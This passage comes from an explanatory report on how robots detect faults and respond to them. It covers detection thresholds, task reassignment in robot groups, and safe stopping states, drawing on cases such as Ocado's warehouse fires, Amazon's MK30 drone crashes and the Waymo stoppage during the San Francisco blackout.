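Ocado says that measures it introduced after a safety review in 2019 helped contain the fire at Erith. This is plausible, but the two fires also started in different ways, in different buildings and at different times of day, so comparing them can't establish which difference mattered most. Once a robot is burning, containment depends on detectors, sprinklers, the building's layout and what people do.

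The fire at Erith disrupted Ocado's business even though the damage was contained. Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) estimates that the business lost about 300,000 orders, worth some £35 million in revenue, in just over six weeks. The site was handling some orders within a week, but Ocado added temporary safety measures and didn't expect to restore full capacity until the end of November. Some of the lost business was therefore probably due to these precautions. According to InternetRetailing's *Ocado reports sales growth as it expands its infrastructure*, Ocado said by February 2022 that it had upgraded to a new series of robots that would prevent fires from starting for the same reasons.

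### Passing work to healthy robots

The simplest way for a group to contain a fault is for healthy robots to keep their distance from the faulty one. They may also be able to remove it. *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2013) presents a method, inspired by the synchronised flashing of fireflies, in which working robots detect failed ones and can drag them away. Bjerknes and Winfield warn that partly failed robots may be much harder to detect and isolate.

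If the robots have separate tasks, the group must also decide who takes over the faulty robot's work. Cline, Macaranas and Farzan (2026), in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, describe a system that does this by tracking how much of its task each robot has completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system predicts each robot's progress and compares the prediction with the next measurement:

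d = (measured progress − predicted progress)² / expected variance

For a healthy robot, d averages about 1. If d stays well above that, or if progress nearly stops, the system labels the robot "suspect", then "faulty" if the problem continues. This works for different kinds of robot because the system doesn't have to identify which part has broken.

The system then chooses the task assignments with the lowest total score. Using a suspect robot adds a moderate penalty to the score, so that robot gets work only when no healthier robot is a good substitute. Using a faulty robot either adds a very large penalty or is banned completely. Cline and colleagues demote suspect robots before excluding them because an immediate ban could leave a task with no robot able to do it.

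The system also adds a penalty for changing assignments, equal to a constant, λ, times the total change. Moving one whole task from one robot to another adds 2λ, since one robot loses a task and another gains it. Without this penalty, a robot whose label kept switching between healthy and suspect might repeatedly lose and regain the same task.

Cline and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with four robots and three tasks, leaving one robot spare. In one test, the progress measurements for a working robot became noisier, and the system labelled it faulty 11 steps (1.1 seconds) later. The spare couldn't do the faulty robot's task, so a third robot took over that task and the spare took over the third robot's. In another test, a robot's rate of progress was slightly off. The system detected this after 8 steps, and the spare took over directly. The robots completed all three tasks in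 both tests.

Small faults were harder to detect. Detection accuracy was only 47 per cent when measurement noise was about a third above normal, but close to 100 per cent once the noise was more than 50 per cent above normal. If a robot stopped reporting its progress, detection took tens of steps, because the system stops declaring new faults when its estimates become too uncertain. A group could therefore keep relying on a faulty robot for some time.

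Cline and colleagues conclude that their method keeps tasks covered better than immediate exclusion alone, but they give no figures for that comparison. They leave for future work tests on real robots and tests with several faults at once.

### When withdrawal overloads the others

If there is no spare robot, withdrawing a faulty one may overload the rest and cause more faults, as with the four motors of the lifting platform. Winfield and Nembrini doubt that this applies to their swarm, where a failed robot may delay the others but doesn't otherwise add to their work. In Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm, losing a robot can even help, because smaller swarms move faster as long as at least five robots are working. But overload is a serious objection to withdrawing robots that share a fixed amount of work, such as moving boxes in a warehouse.

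Suppose ten robots have to move 900 boxes an hour, and each is designed to carry 90. At that load, each robot has a 1 per cent chance of developing a fault in any hour, and that chance doubles for every 5 extra boxes it carries an hour. One robot develops a fault, and the operator has four options for the next hour.

| Response | Boxes per healthy robot | Total boxes moved | Chance that a healthy robot develops a fault |
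|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the faulty robot at full work | 90 | 900 | 9% |
| Withdraw it and share out all its work | 100 | 900 | 31% |
| Withdraw it and leave its work undone | 90 | 810 | 9% |
| Limit it to 50 boxes and share out the rest | 94 | 900 | 15% |

Sharing out all the work more than triples the chance of another fault. If a second robot then drops out, the remaining eight must carry 112.5 boxes each, and the chance of a third fault within an hour is 87 per cent. If repairs take an hour, the extra load causes about 0.3 further faults on average after the first withdrawal and about 1.5 after the second, which puts the branching model's follow-on number above 1.

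On these figures, the objection holds against passing on all of the faulty robot's work, but not against withdrawing it. The operator can avoid overloading the others by leaving 90 boxes an hour unmoved. Keeping the robot at full work would also spare the others extra load, but with an unexplained fault it might cause harm or block their way. Limiting it to 50 boxes is a reasonable compromise only if there is light work it can do safely, away from the other robots. Cutting repair time from an hour to ten minutes would also help, because the second withdrawal would then cause only about 0.25 further faults.

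Ocado faced a similar problem across its warehouses when the one at Andover, which provided about 10 per cent of the company's capacity, burned down. Ocado told investors that sales would grow more slowly until it could add capacity elsewhere, so it didn't expect its other sites to make up all the lost capacity. After the Erith fire, other warehouses, including the rebuilt one at Andover, made up part of the shortfall, but the business still lost orders.

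A group can also keep some capacity in reserve. If N robots share the work equally and need to be able to lose m of them without overloading the rest, each should normally run at no more than this fraction of its safe load:

(N − m) / N

A group of ten robots would run at 90 per cent of capacity to allow for one withdrawal, or at 80 per cent to allow for two. The group would then do less work than it could at full capacity.

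Even a large reserve may not be enough if many robots withdraw for the same reason, as when Waymo's driverless cars stopped across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. A group that demotes suspect robots before excluding them has some protection, because it can still give them essential work when no healthy robots are left. But if the shared problem has made all of them unsafe, the group should leave the work undone.

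## How does a robot find out that it is damaged?

A robot can't respond to a fault by slowing down, stopping or leaving its group until something detects the fault. Most automatic detectors compare the robot's sensor readings with those expected from a healthy robot. A program predicts a reading from the robot's commands and a model of its body, then subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get a *residual*. If the residual is larger than a set threshold, the program raises an alarm.

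A healthy robot's residual is rarely zero, because sensors are noisy and no model accounts for every change in load or friction. *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024) notes that this uncertainty can cause false alarms on a healthy machine and missed alarms on a faulty one.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the household robot's software commands the elbow to turn 10 degrees. While the elbow is healthy, the measured turn differs from 10 degrees by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, so about 95 per cent of turns measure between 9.6 and 10.4 degrees. If the motor then weakens and the elbow turns only 9.4 degrees on average, the residual averages −0.6 degrees, but individual residuals still vary randomly around that average.

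*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives formulas for this situation that apply to any machine with normally distributed errors:

chance of a false alarm = 2Q(γ/σ)

chance of detection = Q((γ − μ)/σ) + Q((γ + μ)/σ)

Here γ is the threshold, σ is the standard deviation of the random error, and μ is the size of the shift that the fault causes. Q(z) is the chance that a random error is more than z standard deviations above its average. The table assumes that the elbow makes one turn every 10 seconds.

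| Threshold | False alarms on a healthy elbow | Faulty turns that raise no alarm | Average time to detect the weak motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4° | 16 an hour | 16% | 12 seconds |
| 0.6° | 1 an hour | 50% | 20 seconds |
| 0.8° | 1 every 44 hours | 84% | About 1 minute |

A high threshold mainly delays detection here, because the fault persists and each new turn gives another chance to detect it. The delay grows steeply as faults get smaller. If the motor lost only half as much movement, the 0.8-degree threshold would take about 27 minutes on average to detect the fault.

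Averaging the readings from four turns halves the random error, so the threshold can drop to 0.3 degrees. The detector then misses the weak motor about once in 740 checks and raises a false alarm about every four hours, but each check takes 40 seconds. Averaging reduces only random error, so a heavy bottle that holds the elbow back on every turn would still look just like a weak motor.

Published detection rates can mislead if they leave out the size of the fault. With a threshold of three standard deviations, 99.7 per cent of healthy readings raise no alarm, but *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026), a survey, gives that figure as the probability of detecting a fault. In the elbow example, the same threshold detects only half of the faulty turns.

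More sensors also produce more false alarms. The orbital data centre study considers 100,000 measurements a second and allows one false alarm every ten days. That limit requires an alarm threshold of about 6.8 standard deviations, which can hide faults that develop slowly. The study therefore recommends several layers of checks: fixed limits that trigger an immediate response, slower checks on whether a deviation persists or grows, and comparisons between machines. A fleet of robots could use the same layers.

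The threshold can also change during a task. *Tracking Error Based Fault Tolerant Scheme for Marine Vehicles with Thruster Redundancy* (2025) raises it where a planned path turns abruptly, because even a healthy vehicle strays from its path there. For robots with learned controllers, *FailureSpot* (2026) uses recordings of successful runs to set a threshold that varies during the task.

### Detecting, locating and judging a fault

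An alarm shows only that a reading and a prediction disagree. The elbow's shortfall of 0.6 degrees could come from a weak motor, a stiff joint, a heavier load or a sensor that reads 6 per cent low. To tell these causes apart, the robot needs another measurement that would differ between them. A camera view of the forearm, for example, would show whether the elbow fell short or its sensor misread the angle.

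Judging the extent of the damage is usually harder still. A single reading could mean that the elbow has lost anywhere from 2 to 10 per cent of its movement. More readings would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show how the elbow would behave under a load it hasn't yet carried, or whether the damage is getting worse.

*Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* (2026) scores detection and location separately. It counts a fault as located only if the test raises an alarm and also names the correct input channel, so location can't succeed more often than detection. *RoboDx* (2026) lists twelve possible diagnoses for one wheeled robot, including a steering setting ten times too low, sluggish motors, wheels 10 per cent smaller than the software assumes, several combinations of software faults, and no fault at all. A set of 27 diagnostic probes can tell all twelve apart.

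A detector can be good at noticing faults but poor at identifying them. In *Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems*, Garcia, Salguero and colleagues (2026) simulated a six-jointed arm whose second joint lost motor power, gained friction or vibrated. In one group of runs with a slight loss of power, a method based on the arm's energy flagged 85 per cent as faulty. But it identified the loss of power in only 32 per cent and misidentified it as friction in 53 per cent.

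A robot can quickly locate a fault if engineers know in advance which faults to expect. In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise faults in the 12 leg joints of a four-legged robot with an arm. In a demonstration, it identified the faulty joint about 0.05 seconds after the fault began. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) use a similar network, which needs a short history of readings because a single reading doesn't always reveal a failed motor. Their network chooses from a fixed list of conditions, so it can't correctly identify a fault that isn't on the list.

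An unexpected fault may take much longer to explain than to detect. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for humanoid robots that checks for abnormal readings 50 times a second. A language model suggests the cause only afterwards, for an operator to review. On a set of difficult cases, the model chose the right one of 21 categories 75 per cent of the time.

A robot may therefore need to act cautiously as soon as it detects a fault. Until it locates the fault, it can't reliably choose a repair or recovery routine. If slowing down is safe, the robot can do that with much less knowledge of which part has failed.

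### How reliable are current detectors?

Several studies from 2026 report error rates. Garcia and colleagues compared four kinds of residual on 3,000 simulated runs of their arm. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated four-legged robot faulty sensors and monitored its learned walking controller from outside. In *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026) used recordings from a real four-legged robot, both with all its legs and with one front leg missing. Munn and colleagues tested RAPT in simulation and on a real humanoid.

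| Study | Faulty cases caught | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues, best method | 97% of runs | 0.2% of runs |
| Garcia and colleagues, simplest method | 84% of runs | 5% of runs |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 71% of runs | None of 64 runs |
| Stewart-Height and colleagues | 97% to almost 100% of samples | 16% to 18% of samples |
| Munn and colleagues, in simulation | 67% to 75% of runs, depending on the task | 0.5% of runs |

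These figures aren't directly comparable, because the faults differ and some rates are per run and others per sample. Stewart-Height and colleagues chose a threshold that favoured catching damage over avoiding false alarms. Their robot recorded its sensor readings 60 times a second, so if every flagged sample raised an alarm, a healthy robot would produce nine or ten false alarms a second. A practical version would have to wait for many flagged samples close together before raising an alarm.

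Ziegler and colleagues' monitor raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 5.7 per cent. It missed 186 of 640 faulty runs. Some of these misses may have been harmless, since the robot walked acceptably without any help in 259 of the 640 runs. A simpler detector, which counted readings outside their normal range, never raised an alarm. Its threshold was the highest share of such readings in any one second of the healthy calibration runs, and the researchers didn't test a lower one.

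In a separate test on recordings of each fault, Ziegler and colleagues' method named the right sensor for 27 of 37 faults. This may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers had chosen 10 of the faults partly based on how it performed on them during development. It named the right sensor for 19 of the other 27 faults.

On the real humanoid, RAPT set its thresholds from three minutes of normal operation and then detected 89 per cent of 63 abnormal runs. These included pushes, collisions and extra loads as well as motor failures, so the detection rate covers more than damage.

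A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still give mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 involves a fault, and the detector catches 70 per cent of faults and flags 0.5 per cent of healthy runs. Then only about 1 alarm in 8 is real. In the earlier water delivery example, halting for a test was worthwhile if it revealed severe damage more than about once in 190 halts. With this detector, halting would still be worthwhile if more than about 1 real fault in 24 were severe.

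Detectors that work well in simulation may fail with real sensors. Garcia and colleagues tested their trained detectors with errors added to the velocity readings, equal to 1 per cent of each joint's typical speed. The method that had caught 97 per cent of faulty runs now missed 95 per cent of them, while their own method, which compares planned and actual power, wrongly flagged 99 per cent of healthy runs as faulty. They didn't retrain the detectors for the noise, which might have helped.

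Some monitors for learned controllers look for signs that a task is going wrong rather than for a particular fault. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which needs only recordings of successful runs and a description of the task. It checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent and uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) uses the controller's internal signals instead, and evaluates monitors on both false alarms and how soon they detect a failing run. Such monitors can respond to problems that nobody listed in advance. But a task may stall for reasons unrelated to damage, and a damaged robot may do harm while its task still seems to be going well.

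Measuring false alarms on a real robot can also be hard. *Standing Tall* (2025) tested a method for predicting when a two-legged robot is about to fall. In the hardware tests, a recovery controller took over at every alarm to protect the robot, so the researchers couldn't tell which alarms were false. Any robot that halts at every alarm has the same problem, unless someone examines it afterwards.

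### Faults that raise no alarm

A residual can reveal only faults that affect the measurements it compares. When the household arm's shoulder coupling slipped, the angle reading didn't change, so the residual stayed near zero. A lower threshold wouldn't have helped. Hitomi's check on the position of the Sun had a similar weakness, since it used the satellite's own false estimate.

Some robots judge their condition by how well they perform, but they need working sensors to do this. In *Fault Recovery Through Online Adaptation of Boolean Network Robots*, Baldini, Braccini and Roli (2025) simulated small wheeled robots that regularly tried changes to their controllers and kept those that improved a performance score. The researchers damaged the connections between the sensors and the controller but left the score's inputs intact, because the robots couldn't have evaluated themselves otherwise.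 If a sensor itself fails, both the controller and the score may be wrong.

Feedback control can also hide a fault. If the elbow stops at 9.4 degrees instead of 10, the controller sends more power until it reaches 10. The extra power is then the only sign of the fault, so Garcia and colleagues compared forces and power instead of positions. Even so, they often missed slight extra friction. Their best method caught about half of these cases in the runs with the slowest joint movement and 78 per cent in those with the fastest. This wasn't a controlled test of speed, but it suggests that a robot that moves less may give its detectors less evidence of a fault.

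Finally, some faults cause harm before any detector can respond. If a gripper holding a bottle suddenly opens above somebody's lap, an alarm a tenth of a second later won't stop the bottle from falling.

### Planning for a sudden failure

Nguyen and colleagues start from the assumption that some failures are inevitable and undetectable. Instead of trying to detect them, a planner asks at each point on a path what the robot would hit if it failed there, and how bad the result would be. It looks for the path that minimises this total:

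Σₜ [ V(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) + w × Σⱼ Σᵢ Pₜ(xₜ, eᵢ, rⱼ | F) × S(eᵢ, rⱼ) ]

V is the cost of moving from one state, xₜ₋₁, to the next, xₜ. The term rⱼ stands for the robot's body, the object it carries or that object's contents, and eᵢ stands for a person or thing nearby. P is the probability that rⱼ would harm eᵢ if a failure, F, occurred at that moment. S is the severity of that harm, and the weight w sets how much harm counts relative to efficient movement. The planner adds up the cost of the movement and the weighted harm expected from a failure at each step.

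The formula leaves out how likely a failure is. A designer who thinks failures are equally likely at every step could allow for this through w, but the formula wouldn't account for a heavy load making failure more likely.

To estimate P, Nguyen and colleagues draw a box around the carried object and another around each object beneath it. They divide the area where the boxes overlap, as seen from above, by the area of the smaller box. If half of a bottle's base is above a laptop, P is 0.5. With a severity of 10, that moment adds 5 to the harm term, compared with 1 for a sturdier object with a severity of 2. Moving the bottle clear of the laptop reduces P to zero, although the bottle could still land beside the laptop and splash it.

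The simulator FailBench runs on the physics engine MuJoCo and includes household scenes, several robots and standard path planners. It can change a joint's strength or limits, distort sensor readings, weaken a grip or cut the power while the robot is moving. The paper lists 19 kinds of fault, which can be temporary or permanent and can affect one joint or many. FailBench then records what the robot touches and with how much force.

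The experiment used only one kind of failure, a dropped object. A simulated arm picked up an object and placed it on another, following one of four paths past obstacles with a preset severity of 10 or 2. Nguyen and colleagues ran each path 60 times, with a 25 per cent chance of a drop at a random moment, and set w to 1.

| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total cost | Average harm in simulation |
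|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The formula correctly identified the safest path and the most harmful one. But it predicted slightly less harm on path 1 than on path 3, while in the simulation path 1 led to eight times as much harm as path 3. It also predicted less than a twofold difference between the best and worst paths, compared with about twentyfold in the simulation. Each path had only about 15 drops, so chance may explain part of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues describe the predictions as generally in line with the simulation, but say that their model of what a failure would hit needs refining.

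The choice of weight matters as much as the prediction. With w set to 1, path 2 has the lowest total cost, and the paper calls it the best balance, even though it did the most harm in simulation. Path 3 would have the lowest cost if w were between about 1.2 and 4.7, and path 4 would if w were higher. A small error in the weight could therefore send the robot along a path that does 14 times as much harm.

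An ordinary planner produced the four paths, and the researchers scored them afterwards, so nobody has yet shown that a planner can use the formula to find safer paths. The experiment also leaves out collapsing arms, faulty sensors, spilled liquids and moving people. It assumes the robot knows what every nearby object is and how easily each one could be damaged. Tests on real robots would help, but some faults are risky to create on purpose. When Jo and colleagues tested a real arm, they locked only two of its joints, partly because faults in the others could have damaged the arm.

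### Limits that apply before a fault

If some faults go undetected until they do harm, a robot has to take precautions even while it seems healthy. In the simulation, path 3 had a movement cost 6 per cent higher than path 2 and did 93 per cent less harm. Path 4 reduced the harm by another third but had a movement cost 44 per cent higher than path 3. These figures depend on a few drops in one scene, but they suggest that a small detour around a vulnerable object can be worthwhile even if a large one isn't.

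Speed matters because a robot keeps moving between a fault and the alarm. If detection takes half a second, a hand moving at 1 metre a second travels 50 cm before the alarm, and one moving at 0.2 metres a second travels 10 cm. Braking adds to both distances. Ziegler and colleagues' monitor usually raised its alarm 5.5 seconds after the fault began, the earliest its design allowed. The robot was commanded to walk at 0.5 metres a second, and at that speed it would cover about 2.7 metres before the alarm.

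Slower movement also makes a collision less severe, since halving the speed of a moving arm reduces its energy to a quarter. A lighter load has less energy at the same speed, and a half-full bottle holds less water to scald someone. A bottle carried lower also lands with less energy if it is dropped. Nguyen and colleagues' severity factor doesn't include speed or height, so a planner that used it unmodified would not account for the benefits of moving slower or carrying the bottle lower.

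These limits also slow down healthy robots, unlike a halt after an alarm, so it makes sense to apply them mainly where a failure could do serious harm. A robot that spends a tenth of its working time near people and halves its speed there takes 10 per cent longer to do its work, while halving its speed everywhere would double the time.

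## When is stopping the wrong response?

Once a detector has raised an alarm, the simplest response is for the robot to stop, which can mean different things. The robot can halt with its motors powered and holding their positions, or someone can cut the power, in which case each joint locks or goes limp, depending on its brakes. Safety standards for industrial machines sort stops into categories partly on this basis. Reducing activity is a broader idea that also includes working slowly or doing only a few safe things. The argument for cutting back is a reason to reduce activity, but it is a reason to halt or cut the power only if the robot can hold the resulting position safely.

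*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no single response is safe for every robot. An immediate stop can be hazardous if a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in contact with something. The survey suggests such a robot may instead need to move to a lower-risk state that suits its task.

### Safer states for different robots

Suppose a 60 kg humanoid has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor and is leaning forward by 2 degrees when its ankle motors lose power. If the rest of its body stays rigid, it will be leaning at 45 degrees in a little over a second. The whole fall will release about 530 joules, roughly the energy of a 5 kg weight dropped from 11 metres. Locking the joints helps only if the robot's weight is over its feet and nobody bumps into it, so a robot that freezes in mid-stride also falls.

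It would be safer for the humanoid to sit or kneel before switching off its motors. That takes working leg motors, a reliable balance sensor, a few seconds of power and some clear floor. If a leg is the damaged part, the best remaining option may be to fall away from people.

A robot arm bolted to the floor can't topple, but it can still do harm when it loses power. A suction gripper may drop what it's holding, and an arm without brakes sags onto whatever is below it. Designers can prevent much of this with brakes that clamp when the power fails and grippers that stay shut. But an arm that has pinned someone against a table is more dangerous with its brakes on, because the person stays trapped. That arm should back away slowly, or go loose enough for the person to push it off.

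| Robot | Danger if it halts or loses power | Safer state | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid or two-wheeled robot | It falls over | Sitting, kneeling or resting on a stand | Leg or wheel motors, balance sensor, a few seconds of power |
| Arm holding a load | It drops the load or sags | Load on a clear surface, brakes on | Gripper, enough joints to lower the load, a correct position for the surface |
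| Arm pressing on a person | The person stays trapped | Arm backed away, or loose enough to push | Force sensing and joint control, or brakes that a person can release |
| Drone in flight | It falls | On clear ground with its propellers off | Enough propellers, battery power, a correct height reading, sensors that can find clear ground |
| Car in traffic | It blocks the lane, and other vehicles may hit it | Parked out of the traffic | Steering, brakes, drive power, a clear view of the route |

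In every row, the robot ends up doing less than its normal work, but it must move to reach that state. Damage may have removed the ability that move requires. A designer therefore needs more than one safe state for each robot, and a way to tell which ones the robot can still reach.

### Drones that shut down in the air

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg report, describes two crashes of Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, which has six propellers and takes off and lands vertically. Both happened on 16 December 2024 at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first drone was 217 feet (66 metres) up and preparing to land when false readings from the lidar that measured its height led the software to register a landing and cut power to the propellers. Four minutes later, the same fault cut the second drone's power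 at 183 feet (56 metres).

The US accident record, as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, supports the main point. It gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight. Accounts differ on what caused the sensor error. DroneDJ (2025) and the Bloomberg report both say the update had made the lidar more sensitive to rain. But the final report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) says there was no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

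Switching off an aircraft's propellers is right once it is on the ground. If a false landing signal switches them off at 66 metres, the aircraft hits the ground in less than four seconds (ignoring air resistance), so the software has almost no time to correct the error. A false landing signal is also the most likely explanation for the loss of Mars Polar Lander in 1999.

Two metal switches that Amazon's designers removed from the MK30 might have prevented the crashes, three people familiar with the drone told Bloomberg. The switches were on the underside of the previous model, the MK27, and pressed in when it touched the ground. The MK27's software treated the drone as landed if two of its three sensors, the switches and the lidar, detected the ground, so a false lidar reading alone would not have been enough. Amazon called the report misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate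 the switches, and that the drone now uses several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading can't cause an accident. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the changes in March 2025, Claims Journal reports.

Amazon's drones also have a better response to trouble, which the company calls a safe contingent landing. The drone switches from forward to vertical flight, scans the ground for a clear spot and lands there. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery. The collision damaged its propellers, but the drone landed this way and nobody was hurt, FLYING reports.

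The manoeuvre depends on the drone's sensors. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 test in which staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30 to make it descend. The MK30 hit the cart on the way down and came to rest beside it. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The propellers should have kept turning in the December accident but stopped in February once the drone was on the ground, so a simple rule to stop or to continue would have been wrong in one of the two. In both accidents, the software needed to detect whether the drone had landed safely.

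### A humanoid on the floor

In August 2026 a humanoid robot fell onto its back during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing and began to thrash its arms and legs. Videos show the thrashing and several engineers struggling to hold the robot down, and NDTV (2026) reports that they seemed to have trouble switching it off. According to press and social media accounts, the robot had lost its remote-control link, but these accounts don't establish whether this caused the fall. NDTV names no manufacturer and cites no investigation.

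One guess is that the robot's software was still sending commands meant for a standing robot. Whatever the cause, the incident is a poor argument against cutting power. While the humanoid was upright, a power cut would have made it fall. Once it was on its back, it could no longer fall, and its moving limbs were the main danger to the people around it. A robot can usually detect from the direction of gravity that it is lying down, and could then relax its joints automatically. A switch that works without the radio link would give the staff a second way to stop the robot.

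Safety standards for such machines are still being drafted. *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) covers robots that must actively control their own stability, on legs or wheels. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, which the responsible committee reviews before a wider vote. A separate ISO draft for industrial mobile robots excludes balancing robots, so they depend on the new document for specific rules. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says development began in July 2025 and presents loss of stability as the central design problem.

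Even when finished, the standard will cover only industrial settings, not a humanoid in a home or on a public exhibition floor. The German standards body DIN lists a European version that began in January 2026, and its exclusions include inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. These are among the loads for which it matters most whether the robot halts or sets them down.

### The Waymo stoppage in San Francisco

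Stopping can cause trouble even for a driverless taxi, which seems safe to halt because it can't fall over. This happened across San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Fortune reports that a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, said that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026).

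Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns crossing. The car sometimes also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker advises the car on the safest action but doesn't drive it. The car waits for the answer, which usually comes quickly.

The company said this worked without notable problems for the first five hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Videos showed cars with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of an intersection with other drivers swerving around them. One resident told reporters that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

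At 5:46 pm Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, and he kept texting for the next three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and worked faster to park its cars or return them to its depots. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off. The company says it knows of two cars that emergency crews had to move by hand.

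Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first full explanation, says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The figure shows that the software could usually handle a dark signal, but it is little guide to delay, because a car that waited ten minutes and then crossed would presumably count as a success.

The later filing gives a better measure. It records 1,593 stops in the affected area that lasted at least two minutes and counted, under the regulator's definition, as needing outside help to end. In over 96 per cent of them the car drove on by itself, so staff or others had to clear fewer than 64 by hand. Waymo points out that many may have had other causes, such as heavy traffic. If all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been about one for every four or five signals crossed, so the true ratio was probably lower.

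### Why the requests piled up

Soon after the outage, experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, also considered this possibility. He suggested that the cars' software might instead have rejected the advice it received, or that companies may be bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many for their staff. Waymo's own explanation, a backlog, is closest to the last suggestion, though it doesn't show that the company sorted its requests badly.

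A backlog can grow quickly once requests exceed capacity. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. They can keep up with 9 a minute, but at 12 the queue grows by 2 every minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting and the next car to ask waits six minutes. The waiting cars also slow traffic, which may produce more confusing situations and more requests. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff free the cars can also matter.

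To reduce the number of requests, Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information and lets them cross dark signals with fewer confirmations. In the example, cutting requests from 12 a minute to 6 would clear the queue of 60 in 15 minutes. The company also set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations early on out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

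Philip Koopman, the vehicle safety specialist who analysed the Cruise accident, told reporters that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have problems. According to Waymo's timeline, it suspended service nearly an hour after requests surged. Suspending earlier would probably have helped only if the cars had somewhere to go. Waymo's facilities had also lost power, so it had already begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm.

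The outage brought new calls for stricter rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). CBT News reports that the California Public Utilities Commission began a review, and that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles discussed emergency plans with Waymo and other operators while it worked on rules for remote operation. The commission was already working on rules for robotaxi services. At a hearing on those rules on 9 January, recorded in its *Prehearing Conference* (2026), the commission's judge asked companies how many cars had stopped, for how long, and how this had affected police and fire crews.

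San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2026), filed comments in February on behalf of several city departments, including fire and emergency management. In its reply, Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the rulemaking needed to address.

### What "minimal risk" means

*Minimal risk condition* is the standard term for where an automated vehicle should end up when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, the document from the engineering body SAE that also defines the well-known levels of driving automation. The older definition, as given in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), was only "a condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The April 2021 edition of J3016, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), changed this to a stable,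 stopped condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, uses the same words and adds that the form of the condition depends heavily on where and when the vehicle is designed to operate.

The definition states the purpose of the stop but doesn't limit the remaining risk. Under a note in J3016, the vehicle can stop in its current path of travel. A car stopped in a live lane can therefore meet the definition, even if a human driver would think it a dangerous place to stop.

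In a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith called the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous. He has since pushed for a "floor", a minimum that a stop must meet to count as one. He connects this to the levels of automation. A level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. If a robotaxi pauses in an active lane until a remote worker answers, and a human driver wouldn't pause that way, Smith thinks it arguably belongs at level 3.

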